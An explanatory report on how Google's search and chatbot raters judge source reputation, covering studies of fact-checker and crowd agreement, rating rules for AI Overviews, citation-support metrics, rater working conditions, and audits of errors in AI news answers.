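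Google's rule directly addresses the most common failure in the teaching studies, which was not searching at all. The sample searches in the guidelines should help raters avoid the historian's mistake. Raters who have passed the entry test also know more about judging sources than Aslett's participants were told. It's reasonable to expect these raters to do better than those participants, though probably not as well as professional fact-checkers.

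But the students practised on examples in class with a teacher trained in the method, and practice with feedback isn't the same as reading a manual. Vendors may also give raters such practice, and the practice tests that Shepard used would have helped if they covered reputation.

Time is a more serious problem. Fact-checkers needed nearly three and a half minutes to discover who was behind minimumwage.com, and the six historians who succeeded took six minutes on average. A rater with a few minutes for the whole page might have time only to find the institute and read that it is a nonprofit research organisation. That would be worse than not searching, because the rater would have a reason to trust the site.

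Raters also repeat the task far more often than anyone in these studies. Wineburg and McGrew's participants did six tasks, and Panizza's judged a single post. Practice might make raters faster and better at recognising useful sources, but they might also get bored and start looking only at the first result. An experiment that lasts five minutes or an hour doesn't show either effect.

None of these experiments measured whether reputation research makes Page Quality ratings more accurate. They tested judgements about news, science and political claims, not about whether a shop would deliver an order. Their participants were mainly in the United States, Britain and Canada, whereas Google's raters work worldwide. Data voids may be more common in languages with fewer news websites and a small Wikipedia, but these studies can't show how much harder this makes reputation research.

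Google could test its rule by giving the same pages to two groups of raters and letting only one group research reputation. Investigators with much more time could decide beforehand what rating each page deserved. The pages would need to include honest but obscure websites as well as frauds, because raters who simply distrusted every website would catch the frauds too.

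## Measurements of whether source ratings agree and predict accuracy

Reputation research is useful only if websites with good reputations are more reliable and different raters reach similar verdicts. Google doesn't appear to have published measurements of either for its own raters. The closest evidence is about news websites, which several organisations rate professionally. Experts mostly agree about which of these sites are better, and so do large groups of ordinary people. However, a publisher's rating is a poor guide to whether a particular article is true.

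### How far experts agree

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 websites in total. The largest set, NewsGuard's, had 8,178 sites. The smallest had 60, which eight professional fact-checkers had scored for trustworthiness. The experts also used different methods. For example, NewsGuard applies nine criteria to a whole site, while at Ad Fontes Media, individual articles are rated by at least three analysts with a balance of left, right and centre views.

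The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Lin and colleagues estimated the missing scores statistically and combined the sets into a single score for each site, which accounted for 68% of the variation in the ratings. (They left out NewsGuard's ratings because of its rules on publication.)

The table shows some of the original ratings, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest quality and 1 the highest. Media Bias/Fact Check is an independent website that rates news sources. The last column averages scores that Lasser and colleagues had compiled from several organisations' lists.

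| Website | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Eight fact-checkers | Compiled lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA Today | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Before It's News | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two big newspapers score well above Before It's News in all four columns. The columns differ much more on Common Dreams, a left-wing site that scores 0.75 in one and 0.03 in another.

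Experts who rank sites in the same order can also disagree about where "unreliable" begins. NewsGuard used to advise that a site scoring below 60 out of 100 generally failed to meet basic standards, but *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) counts only sites at 30 or below as low-credibility. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) divides Lin and colleagues' combined score at 0.33 and 0.66, which would make both Fox News (0.53) and MSNBC (0.59) "questionable". Google's raters have the same difficulty because they must choose a label. Two raters could agree that one newspaper has a worse reputation than another but disagree about whether that reputation is bad enough for a Low rating.

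The six sets weren't fully independent. One, the Iffy index, lists sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had already rated low in credibility, so some of the agreement comes from counting the same opinion twice. But Lin and colleagues gave every site missing from the Iffy index a perfect score of 1, which probably made agreement look worse. For example, whatdoesitmean.com got a 1 this way, though the fact-checkers gave it a 0.

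High agreement doesn't prove that the experts are right. Lin and colleagues accept that any bias shared by all six sets of ratings would remain in the combined score. For example, if every expert gave credit for a published corrections policy, they would all underrate an accurate local news site that had never written one.

### Ordinary people rating publishers

MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* describes two surveys by the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and David Rand of MIT, published in 2019. About 1,000 Americans in each survey rated how much they trusted 60 news sites. In one survey, Democrats gave mainstream outlets an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, and Republicans gave them 2.3. Both groups gave highly partisan websites 1.8, while Democrats gave fake news sites 1.9 and Republicans gave them 1.7. Fox News was an exception among the mainstream outlets, with 3.2 from Republicans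 and 2.4 from Democrats.

When Pennycook and Rand weighted the two parties equally, the public's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of the eight fact-checkers. That is higher than any correlation between the expert sets, which is suspicious because the participants did no research and many were rating sites they had never heard of.

The crowd seems to have done so well partly because its members distrusted unfamiliar sites. Pennycook and Rand found that the crowd became much less accurate when they excluded people who didn't know the site. Rand's explanation is that most people who know a fake news site like it. Facebook had planned in 2018 to ask only people familiar with a source, which would have given those fans more influence.

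Distrusting the unfamiliar was a good strategy for these 60 sites, because 20 were mainstream outlets, 22 were highly partisan and 18 published fake news. The sample included no group of honest but obscure sites, such as small-town newspapers, on which this strategy would have failed. The correlation of 0.90 therefore shows that the public can tell well-known news organisations from dubious ones, but not that they can tell a good unknown site from a bad one, which is the harder part of a rater's job.

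Pennycook and Rand suggested showing people some of a site's content before asking whether they trust it. Google's raters examine the page and then look for outside evidence, so they should depend less on whether they recognise a site's name.

### Ordinary people rating articles

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) asked 1,128 Americans to judge individual articles. Facebook supplied 207 articles, favouring those that its systems flagged as likely to be misleading, that were spreading widely or that concerned health or civic issues. Each person read only the headline and opening of 20 articles, and half of the participants also saw the publisher's web address. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles.

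The fact-checkers often disagreed. They all chose the same category for only 49% of the articles, and the average correlation between their accuracy scores was 0.62. The correlation was lower for political articles (0.56) than for the rest (0.69).

When people saw the publisher's address, the average rating from a politically balanced group of eight correlated at 0.58 with the average rating from three fact-checkers. For a group of 22, the correlation was 0.66. Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd can match professionals, but their comparison slightly favors the crowd. They in effect compare the 0.66 with the correlation of 0.62 between individual fact-checkers, whose ratings contain more random error than an average of three. If a fourth fact-checker correlated at 0.62 with each of the others, and all their scores were equally spread out, the fourth would correlate at about 0.72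 with the average of the other three. The crowd's result is still impressive, given that its members spent 36 seconds on each article.

Naming the publisher raised the correlation by only 0.03 to 0.06, and the improvement was statistically significant only for groups of 24 or more. This is weak evidence about reputation research, because seeing an address is very different from looking up who is behind it. Allen and colleagues think a publisher's name helps most when it conflicts with the impression the headline gives, as when a trusted source publishes something that sounds implausible. Most of their headlines sounded implausible, so the name may help even less with ordinary news.

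Godel, Sanderson and colleagues got a less favourable result in *Moderating with the Mob* (2021). They had ordinary Americans and professional fact-checkers evaluate 135 popular articles from low-quality news sites within 72 hours of publication. *A Modest Ox* (2021), the team's own account in Tech Policy Press, reports that a crowd's most common answer was right less than 63% of the time. A single fact-checker agreed with the most common answer of the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. Crowds of people who knew a lot about politics reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the crowd's answers reached 68%, close to the fact-checkers' 69.4% on the articles used for that test.

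Godel and colleagues' participants read whole articles, and read them before most fact-checks could have appeared, whereas many of Allen and colleagues' articles were months or years old. The choice of publishers may matter even more. Allen and colleagues' articles came from both mainstream and low-quality sites, so knowing that one publisher was better than another could help. Godel and colleagues used only low-quality sites, so people had to work out which articles from bad publishers were true, and a reputation search wouldn't have helped much with that either.

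### From a publisher's average to a single claim

A publisher's rating describes its articles on average, so applying it to each article can lead to mistakes. In an invented example, 95 of every 100 articles in the Harbour Times are true, but only 60 of every 100 in the Daily Bugler. A reader who knows their reputations takes 100 articles from each, believes everything in the Times and rejects everything in the Bugler. The reader believes 5 false articles and rejects 60 true ones, making 65 mistakes. Someone who believed all 200 articles would make only 45.

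The ratings of the two papers are correct, and following them protected the reader from 40 false stories. That could be worth missing 60 true ones if the false stories were about medicines. But the reader still doesn't know which of the Bugler's articles were false, and the ratings don't protect against the 5 false stories in the Times. If the Times has ten times as many readers, those 5 will reach more people than the Bugler's 40.

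Low-quality sites also publish many true articles. In *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024) took the most popular article of the day from each of five groups of American news sites on 31 weekdays. Three of the groups consisted of low-quality sites, which supplied 93 of the 155 articles. Six fact-checkers judged 102 articles true and 37 false or misleading, and couldn't settle the other 16. Even if all 53 false, misleading or unsettled articles came from low-quality sites, at least 40 of the 93 articles from those sites were true. The proportion might differ for less popular articles.

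One reason is that low-quality sites often reprint articles from better ones, as Lin and colleagues point out. A rater could find the same Associated Press report on a respected newspaper's site and on a notorious one. The rater's reputation research would count in favour of the first copy and against the second, though the text was identical.

Judging a publisher by one article is just as risky. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) tests an automated system that rates websites by analysing their articles. The system got 11 of 91 sites wrong. For three of those 11 (Fox News, Facebook and the commentary site Twitchy), it had only one article to analyse, and it rated two of the three highly credible when the correct label was low. A Google rater who sees one good page and assumes the rest of the site is similar could make the same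 mistake, and reputation research helps most in such cases.

Source ratings are also available immediately. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the social network X, labels posts by the publisher they link to, because nobody has checked a claim when a post first appears. Raters are often in the same position with a new article. The publisher's record gives them a reasonable first estimate of its accuracy, which they should revise if they can check the claim.

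### Political disputes

Agreement among experts is unlikely to persuade people who distrust those experts to accept a rating. Allen and colleagues cite a poll in which 70% of Republicans, and half of all Americans, thought fact-checkers were biased. In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, replaced professional fact-checkers with notes written by users. *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, a review of 21 studies from 2022 to 2025, concludes that users' notes are faster and easier to produce in large numbers, but that people generally trust professionals more.

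When users write fact-checking notes, someone still has to judge which sources have no political slant. The title of *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* indicates that people find a note more helpful when it cites such a source.

The same problem affects research on the subject. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compares the sources cited by Wikipedia and by Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia. It first uses English Wikipedia's own list of reliable and unreliable sources, which is not a neutral standard for judging a rival. It then repeats the comparison with Lin and colleagues' combined scores, and the result is similar. Sites that scored at least 0.6 received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. The second test makes the result more convincing, but a reader who thinks mainstream fact-checkers are all biased in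 the same direction would object to both.

A rater who looks up a partisan news site will find these disputes. Google tells raters to set aside their own politics, but they still have to decide whose opinion of Fox News to believe. The surveys suggest this is mainly a problem for well-known outlets, since Democrats and Republicans gave fake news sites almost equally low ratings.

### Websites that nobody has rated

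NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* reports that the company covers more than 35,000 sources, whose publishers account for over 95% of online engagement with news. But much of what people link to isn't news. In the Bluesky study, about 6.2 million posts contained a link, and NewsGuard had rated the linked website in only 16% of them. The study of X could label only 2.2% of all its posts. Most citations in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia went to sites without a score.

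The evidence about agreement therefore covers a small and unusual part of the web. Google's raters also judge shops, recipes, forums and medical pages. None of these measurements shows whether people agree about a furniture shop's reputation, or whether a good reputation predicts that the shop will deliver its orders.

One score for a whole website can also hide differences between topics. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) uses a model to estimate how reliable Wikipedia's editors consider a source in different subjects. Wikipedia's own list describes the Huffington Post as fairly reliable on non-political topics, yet the model gave it a 7% probability of being reliable in articles about Covid-19. The model also makes obvious mistakes, such as rating YouTube as reliable on climate change. But the general variation between topics supports Google's instruction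 to research a website's reputation for the topic of the page.

### The advantage of established sources

A website must attract attention before it can have a reputation, and most attention goes to large, old, English-language and mainstream organisations. Allen and colleagues make a similar argument about publisher ratings in general, which they say unfairly punish new and specialised outlets because people distrust names they don't know.

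Parts of Google's *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* (2025) add to the advantage of larger newsrooms. The guidelines treat prestigious awards as strong evidence of a news website's good reputation, and a two-person newsroom is less likely to win one.

Combining more lists doesn't necessarily help. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* merges lists from many organisations, but it only includes lists that reputable users, such as newspapers of record or scientific institutions, already rely on. It also includes 365 European websites used by Courrier International, a French weekly that translates foreign journalism. This should reduce the dependence on English, but the editors of an established magazine had still chosen those publications.

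Google's guidelines treat a small website with no reputation as neither good nor bad. This rule is sensible but limited. *CRED-1* (2026), a dataset of websites with known credibility problems, comes with a similar instruction to treat unlisted sites as unknown rather than reliable.

Under the rule, raters don't mark a small site down for lacking a reputation, but they can still mark a famous competitor up for having one. The small site has to earn the same rating from its content and expertise alone.

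Raters may also find it hard to feel neutral about unfamiliar sites. The people in Pennycook and Rand's surveys distrusted such sites, but nobody had told them not to, so the surveys can't show how well an instruction would work. Google's raters have at least read the rule and passed a test on the manual.

Treating obscurity as neutral is sometimes less accurate than treating it as a warning. Most of the obscure sites among those 60 news sites were bad, so obscurity was a useful warning there, but it would indicate almost nothing about the quality of a plumber's website. Google partly allows for this by limiting the neutrality rule to small websites and ordinary people who post.

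When a site has no reputation information, Google wants raters to look harder at everything else. Heuer and Glassman (2024) give some support for this in *Reliability Criteria for News Websites*. They identify 11 criteria that people use to judge news sites and consider six of them difficult to manipulate. The six include reputation, but also the content, the authors, the site's professional standards and the sources it uses, which a rater can at least begin to check for an unknown site. Authors are a less convincing example of a criterion that is difficult to manipulate now that anyone can generate a portrait and a biography in a minute.

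The rule about finding no reputation information gives the least protection to websites with very little of it. A few unfair reviews make little difference to a large shop with thousands. But if the only thing written about a village bakery is an angry post by a former employee, the rule no longer applies, because the rater has found something. Google tells raters to be especially careful when there are only a few customer reviews, and the bakery depends on them following that instruction.

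## What raters of generated answers are asked to check

Raters need a name to research reputation, and a generated answer doesn't come with a useful one. Under Google's guidelines, they judge an AI Overview mainly by how well it serves the searcher. They have to research reputation only if the task also includes rating the quality of a linked page. Researchers have written other instructions for rating AI answers, but under most of these, raters check either whether the cited page supports the answer or whether the page is reliable, not both.

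### How the guidelines treat an AI Overview

Google divides a results page into blocks. An ordinary web result shows a title, an address and a snippet of text, and the searcher has to click on it to get much more. A "Special Content Result Block", such as a weather forecast or a list of an actor's films, shows its content directly on the results page. An AI Overview fits this description. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) notes that the new AI Overview examples seem to mirror the older ones for featured snippets (extracts from web pages) and knowledge panels (boxes of facts). The rules for those older blocks are therefore probably the best guide to how raters should treat an overview.

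Raters score a generated answer on the Needs Met scale and have to decide whether people would click on its links. If most people wouldn't, raters score the text alone. If some or many would, raters may also consider the linked pages, and both the text and the pages must be helpful to justify a high score.

This rule works well for a weather forecast but is awkward for an AI Overview. Someone who feels that a summary has fully answered their question has no reason to click on its sources, so the more complete and confident the text seems, the more reason a rater has to ignore them.

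Some tasks come with special instructions that leave the rater no choice about what to look at:

| Rating | What the rater judges | Reputation research required? |
|---|---|---|
| Needs Met | The text, and the linked pages if people would click | No |
| Block Content Needs Met | The text alone, without opening any links | No |
| Landing Page Needs Met | The linked pages alone | No |
| Page Quality | The linked page | Yes |

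A rater who scores only the block's content can't check citation support, or whether a source says what the answer attributes to it. They could search elsewhere to see whether a claim is true, but they aren't allowed to open the page cited for it. A rater who scores only the landing pages sees the sources but doesn't assess the answer's text. Google could therefore collect both ratings for the same overview without anyone having compared the text with the pages.

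Separating them makes sense because Google may want to know how useful the text is by itself, but doing so would make a false citation very hard to catch.

Raters give a Page Quality rating only if the task includes a slider for it, and they base it on the linked page, never on the overview. Google refers to "the landing page" in the singular and doesn't explain what to do when a block links to six pages. If there is a slider, the rater has to research the website and the author, as usual. Raters may therefore investigate an overview's sources thoroughly or not at all, depending on which sliders Google put in the task.

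Trust affects ratings on the Needs Met scale. Before giving Fully Meets to a simple fact, raters must check that it is accurate, comes from a trustworthy source, and matches expert consensus where there is one. Informational results must be accurate to get Highly Meets, the next rating down, and medical pages must reflect the medical consensus unless the searcher clearly wants an alternative view. The September 2025 edition added election and voting information to the definition of YMYL topics, according to Search Engine Roundtable, so an overview about how to register to vote now clearly falls under the stricter standards.

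But a rater can meet most of these requirements by checking the claim, without finding out who is behind the source. In one example, a result block gives a customer service number for Air Canada, and Google tells raters to look the number up on the airline's website. The number there is different, so the block gets a rating of Fails to Meet.

This is the opposite of reputation research, in which raters exclude the company's website from the search. Both instructions are right, because an airline is the best source for its own phone number but a poor one for how well it treats its passengers. A rater of generated answers may have to use both methods to check a single paragraph.

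### Camels, ice cream and guitars

Haynes (2025), a search consultant, counted three new AI Overview examples in the September edition, one rated Slightly Meets and two rated Fails to Meet. Google shows the results as pictures and seldom says in its written explanations what type of result block each one is. The only explanation that uses the word "overview" is for a result about the price of a camel, which Google lists under Moderately Meets, and that doesn't fit Haynes' count.

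The searcher in that example is in Las Vegas and wants to know how much a camel costs. Google considers the answer a helpful starting point that doesn't fully cover what someone there might want, such as the local price or the cost of looking after the animal. In another example, someone in Santa Cruz wants to compare the non-dairy options at two ice cream shops. The response mentions only a single vegan sorbet at one of them and gets a rating of Fails to Meet.

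Both explanations are about missing information. Google doesn't discuss where the camel prices came from, whether the linked pages contained them, or whether one of those pages belonged to a camel seller. That is reasonable for examples of usefulness, and a poor answer about sorbet is unlikely to do much harm. But a rater who learned to judge overviews from these two examples would look for missing information rather than bad sources.

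Some other examples in the guidelines contain plain mistakes. One block credits the invention of stairs to Werner Bösendörfer. Another answers a question about how many octaves a guitar has with the number for a piano, and links to a good page about pianos.

Google rates the piano block Fails to Meet and gives the page behind it a Page Quality rating between Medium+ and High. Both ratings are correct. The page's author did nothing wrong, and a rater can find the mistake only by comparing the answer with the question, not by researching the author's reputation.

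Raters also see a copy of the block, not the live version. Google warns that the copy may be hours or days old, so raters should assume that the information was current when the copy was made and not mark the block down as outdated, unless the task says otherwise. This rule is necessary for share prices and weather, but a rater who notices old information in a generated answer can't easily tell whether the model relied on an old page or the copy itself is old. The rule encourages raters not to mark the answer down in either case.

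Google tells raters who look up an unfamiliar query not to rely on the top results, and not to rate a page highly just because it ranks first. That advice is also useful for checking an AI Overview, because a rater who searches Google to do so may well find another AI Overview at the top.

### What changes when a model writes the answer

In November 2026 Google published an explanation of how its AI features choose their links, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, quotes the steps, which for an AI Overview are roughly these:

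1. Google's systems examine the ranked search results to make sure they are relevant to the query, and give the model snippets from them.
2. The model may run related searches to cover different parts of the question, which Google calls "query fan-out".
3. The model writes its response from these results, then cites and links to pages that support it.
4. Google's systems choose which of the supporting links to show. They balance relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

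Several of these steps make a rater's job harder. If the model works from a snippet, it may miss a warning further down the page. The rater sees the finished text with a selection of links that Google chose partly for the layout, so the page behind a claim may not be among them.

Google also says these features are integrated with its core ranking and quality systems. This is the best argument for not repeating reputation research on every overview. If raters have already marked down a fraudulent shop, and the ranking systems have learned from their ratings, the shop's pages should rarely reach the model. The argument is weaker when the only evidence of fraud was on other websites, because the ranking models may not have access to it.

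#### Where the errors come from

AI Overviews had an embarrassing start in 2024, with advice to glue cheese to pizza and eat one rock a day, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Google (2024) said that overviews generally don't make things up as other AI products might, because they are built to show only information that top web results back up. It said errors usually happen because the system misinterprets the query, misunderstands a nuance of language on the web, or has little good information to work with.

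A rater would need a different check for each of these. Comparing the answer with the query should expose a misinterpretation, as with the piano. To catch a misunderstood nuance, the rater has to read the passage in context on the cited page. If good information is scarce, both checks may fail, because a hoax can answer the question directly and support every word of the overview. The rater would then have to research the source. Google says it designed overviews to appear only where it has high confidence in the responses. This should reduce the third problem, but only if the system detects that its sources are poor.

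A generated answer can be wrong even when its source is good. Search Engine Land describes two mistakes from a New York Times analysis of AI Overviews. For a query about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's website but said there was no record of his induction. In the other, it gave Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date. Google replied that the analysis had "serious holes", used a flawed benchmark and didn't reflect what people actually search for. These objections apply more to the Times' estimate of how often overviews are wrong than to the two examples.

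A model can also make a claim sound more certain than it was in the source. The guidelines include an example of a search for the length of the film *Oppenheimer*, with a result that quotes one of the actors, who thinks the film is almost three hours long. Google rates the result Fails to Meet because the actor's uncertainty gives the reader little confidence in the answer. A model that summarised the page as "*Oppenheimer* is almost three hours long" would stay close to the source's wording but leave out the uncertainty, so the reader would no longer see a reason to doubt the answer.

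Other errors come from combining pages. Suppose one website says that a hiking trail is open all year, and another says that a different trail of the same name is suitable for wheelchairs. A model that merged the two could direct a wheelchair user to the wrong trail, even though both pages are accurate and both publishers have excellent reputations.

#### Whose reputation?

The guidelines' closest equivalent to a generated answer is an encyclopedia article without a named author, which raters judge partly by the website's reputation. For an AI Overview, that website is Google. A rater who searched for `google -site:google.com` would find a lot about the company, but not whether a particular claim in the overview, such as one about camel prices, is correct.

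So the rater has to research the sources instead, and there may be half a dozen of them. Averaging their reputations wouldn't work, because the reader may act on a claim from the worst source. For example, an answer about a blood pressure drug might draw on five excellent hospital websites but take the dose from a company that sells supplements.

Website owners can also find bad citations, and Google explains what they should do if its AI features misattribute their content. A clinic cited for advice it never gave has a strong reason to complain. But most owners won't see most of the answers that cite them, and the owner of a bad website has no reason to complain about an overview that repeats its content accurately.

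### Citation support and source reliability

Suppose an AI answer claims that magnesium cures insomnia and links to a shop that sells magnesium. If the shop makes the same claim, a rater who checked only whether the source supports the answer would approve it, even though the source is unreliable. A rater who checked only whether the source is reliable would approve the same answer if it linked to a hospital page, even if that page described the evidence as weak and so didn't support the claim.

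Early research projects differed on whether raters should check how well sources supported each claim, how trustworthy the sources were, or both. In 2021 OpenAI built WebGPT, a model that searched the web and answered questions with references, and had raters assess both. OpenAI wanted the model to collect references partly so that raters could judge accuracy without doing difficult independent research. This makes rating faster, but it moves away from lateral reading because raters rely on passages selected by the model whose answers they are checking.

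Rashkin and colleagues took a narrower approach in their framework, "Attributable to Identified Sources". A rater first checks that a statement is understandable, then decides whether it would be fair to put "according to this source" in front of it. Raters do not judge whether the source is reliable. If a model repeats a website's claim that the moon is hollow and cites the website, the statement passes.

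Leaving out the publisher's reputation makes the question much easier to settle, because two raters who disagree can reread the same passage without having to agree about the publisher. Even professional raters of news sites sometimes disagree about publishers.

In 2023 Liu, Zhang and Liang, at Stanford University, used citation support to audit four search engines that write answers. They defined two measures:

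- Citation recall is the proportion of an answer's statements that its citations fully support.
- Citation precision is the proportion of its citations that support the statement they are attached to.

If an answer makes four statements and its citations fully support three of them, its recall is 75%. If it has five citations and four support their statements, its precision is 80%. An audit needs both measures because an answer with ten statements and one supporting citation could have perfect precision but only 10% recall, while an answer with a dozen links after every sentence might have high recall and poor precision. Neither measures whether the cited pages are accurate.

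Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reports that the raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They also rated how fluent and useful the answers seemed. Checking whether a page contains a claim is a good task for people without specialist training, because they can usually do it even if they couldn't judge whether the claim is true. Medical and legal pages are an exception, since a layperson may miss a small difference in wording that could matter a lot.

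Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, rate the sources instead. Their eight measures include a page's relevance, accuracy, objectivity, freshness, clarity, and authority or accountability. They collected 3,996 sources cited in response to 100 queries, which ranged from factual questions to shopping. People labelled some of the data, and the team calibrated an AI evaluator whose ratings closely matched the experts'.

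It is useful to rate accuracy and objectivity separately because a shop's page about its own product might be accurate but one-sided. But *SourceBench* treats authority as a signal about the page, whereas raters doing reputation research look for evidence of it in other sources.

| Instructions | Does the source support the answer? | Is the source reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Asked for each claim | Asked for the sources the answer relies on |
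| Attributable to Identified Sources | The main question | Set aside |
| Liu and colleagues | Measured as recall and precision | Not measured |
| Jin and colleagues | Not the aim | The main question |
| Google's Needs Met rating | No separate question | Matters for high ratings, but raters don't have to research reputation |
| Google's Page Quality rating of a linked page | Not asked | Asked, with reputation research |

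Of the ratings in the table, only Google's Page Quality rating has a written rule requiring raters to search for independent opinions of the source. It is also the rating least connected to the generated answer, because raters score the linked page as if the overview didn't exist.

### The people who rate Google's chatbot

Google publishes its manual for search raters, but its instructions for rating its chatbot are known mostly through journalists. Alba (2023) spoke to six contract workers and saw some of their documents for the Bloomberg article *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*. Thousands of people worked on Bard (later renamed Gemini) through companies including Appen and Accenture, for as little as $14 an hour.

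#### "Quick web search"

Bard's raters judged whether an answer was helpful using guidelines with six points, including how specific, fresh and coherent it was. They also had to check that it wasn't inaccurate, deceptive or misleading. For this they could rely on their "current knowledge or quick web search", and when rating helpfulness they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check".

In one example from the instructions, the AI answered a question about who Michael Jackson was and dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983, though it came out in 1988. The guidelines called the mistake minor in the context of the question. This is defensible, because the wrong date for one film will hardly mislead somebody who wants to know who Jackson was. But a rater has to notice an error before judging whether it is minor, and a wrong date in a fluent paragraph is easy to miss without a fact check.

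The advice to do a quick search is also much vaguer than Google's four sample searches for reputation. Raters could look up the claim, look up the source, or rely on memory. The untrained searchers in Aslett and colleagues' experiments weren't rating chatbots, but their results are a reason to doubt that a quick search is better than none.

Alba says Bard's raters were frequently asked whether an answer contained verifiable evidence. One example in the instructions discussed what a rater could use to find the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Raters could have as little as three minutes to audit an answer.

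Google replied that some of the workers worried about accuracy might have been rating tone, presentation or other qualities. That's a fair point, since a project can have one group rate accuracy and another rate tone. But the workers told Alba that they didn't know where the answers came from or where their feedback went, so they couldn't easily tell how much depended on them. Google also said that ratings don't directly affect what its models produce, and that it has many other ways of improving accuracy. In the same statement, though, it said that it used a sliding scale to get "more precise feedback to improve these models", so the ratings evidently had some effect on Bard, even if it was indirect.

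Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater who had written to Congress about the risks of hurried work, said that a type of AI flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputed this and said that Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Appen didn't comment. Raters could comment on individual tasks but had no other way to contact Google, which would make it hard for them to report a fault in the instructions.

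#### Rating subjects they don't know

In December 2024 TechCrunch reported a change in the rules for contractors who rated Gemini through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, raters could previously skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise" in a subject such as coding or maths. Under the new rule, as given in Kowatek's repost of the article, they could no longer skip prompts because they needed specialised knowledge. They had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful.

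Google told Engadget that its raters do a wide range of tasks across many products. Raters who know no chemistry can still judge whether an explanation of it is well organised. But if most raters of a chemistry answer approve of the style and leave the chemistry to someone else, a polished wrong answer could get a good overall score. The raters' notes would prevent this if Google took them into account when combining the ratings, but it is unclear from the articles whether it did.

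The guidelines tell search raters to release a task if they have researched the query and still don't understand it. On Page Quality tasks, search raters can also use reputation research when they don't know the subject. Raters of generated answers are instead told to "Rate the parts of the prompt you understand", which gives them no similar method for handling an unfamiliar subject.

#### GlobalLogic and AI Overviews

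Search raters and chatbot raters aren't clearly separate groups. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* quotes a September 2025 Guardian report that said thousands of people employed through GlobalLogic rated both Gemini and AI Overviews. Some people who judge overviews may therefore work from instructions other than the public guidelines. Those instructions could include questions about sources that the guidelines leave out, or they could omit reputation research altogether.

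*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), on the sociologist Antonio Casilli's website, reproduces the Guardian's report, for which the newspaper interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic employees. They described ten-minute tasks, tightening deadlines and working in isolation from one another.

Half a dozen former GlobalLogic workers made similar complaints to The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 about how the company treated them. One compared the job to marking a paper that a high school student had plagiarised from the internet. CWA, an American communications workers' union, quotes a GlobalLogic writing evaluator who felt treated like a robot. People who speak to journalists and unions are probably unhappier than average, and the interviews can't show how common their experience was. The complaint about deadlines is more convincing than the rest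 because it came from workers at different companies, two years apart, and Alba also saw deadlines in documents.

Even ten minutes is a short time to check the sources of one answer. Jin and colleagues' 3,996 sources came from 12 systems answering 100 queries, an average of just over three per answer. A professional working at the speed of Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers on minimumwage.com would take about 11 minutes to investigate that many sources, before checking whether any of them supported the answer. Most sources would probably take less time, because that website's owner was hard to identify and a rater who sees the same hospital cited every day needn't look it up each time. But a rater with three minutes would have to choose between researching one unfamiliar source and reading the answer properly.

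## Audits of the sources behind generated answers

A generated answer can go wrong because the cited page doesn't support the claim, because the page supports it but comes from an unreliable publisher, or because the answer omits or distorts something important in a good page. Reputation research mainly catches unreliable publishers. In audits of news and health answers, unsupported claims and missing context seem to be bigger problems, though few audits have measured source quality and citation support in the same answers.

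### News answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists judged 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Significant problems were most common in sourcing, affecting 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy and 14% for context.

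Reputation research would have caught some of these errors. When Czech Radio asked why President Zelensky doesn't wear suits, ChatGPT and Copilot both cited prvnizpravy.cz. According to the broadcaster, the Czech army's secret service had named the site as a source of Russian disinformation, and some internet providers blocked it when Russia invaded Ukraine. A rater who searched for the site's address would probably have found this out.

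A reputation search would not have exposed the error in Perplexity's claim that Tagesschau, a German public news programme, "describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal". The cited report doesn't contain that description. Gemini made two mistakes in one answer about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It quoted a satirical Radio France programme as serious evidence, and it linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. A rater who looked up Radio France and the Telegraph would have found that both are long-established news organisations.

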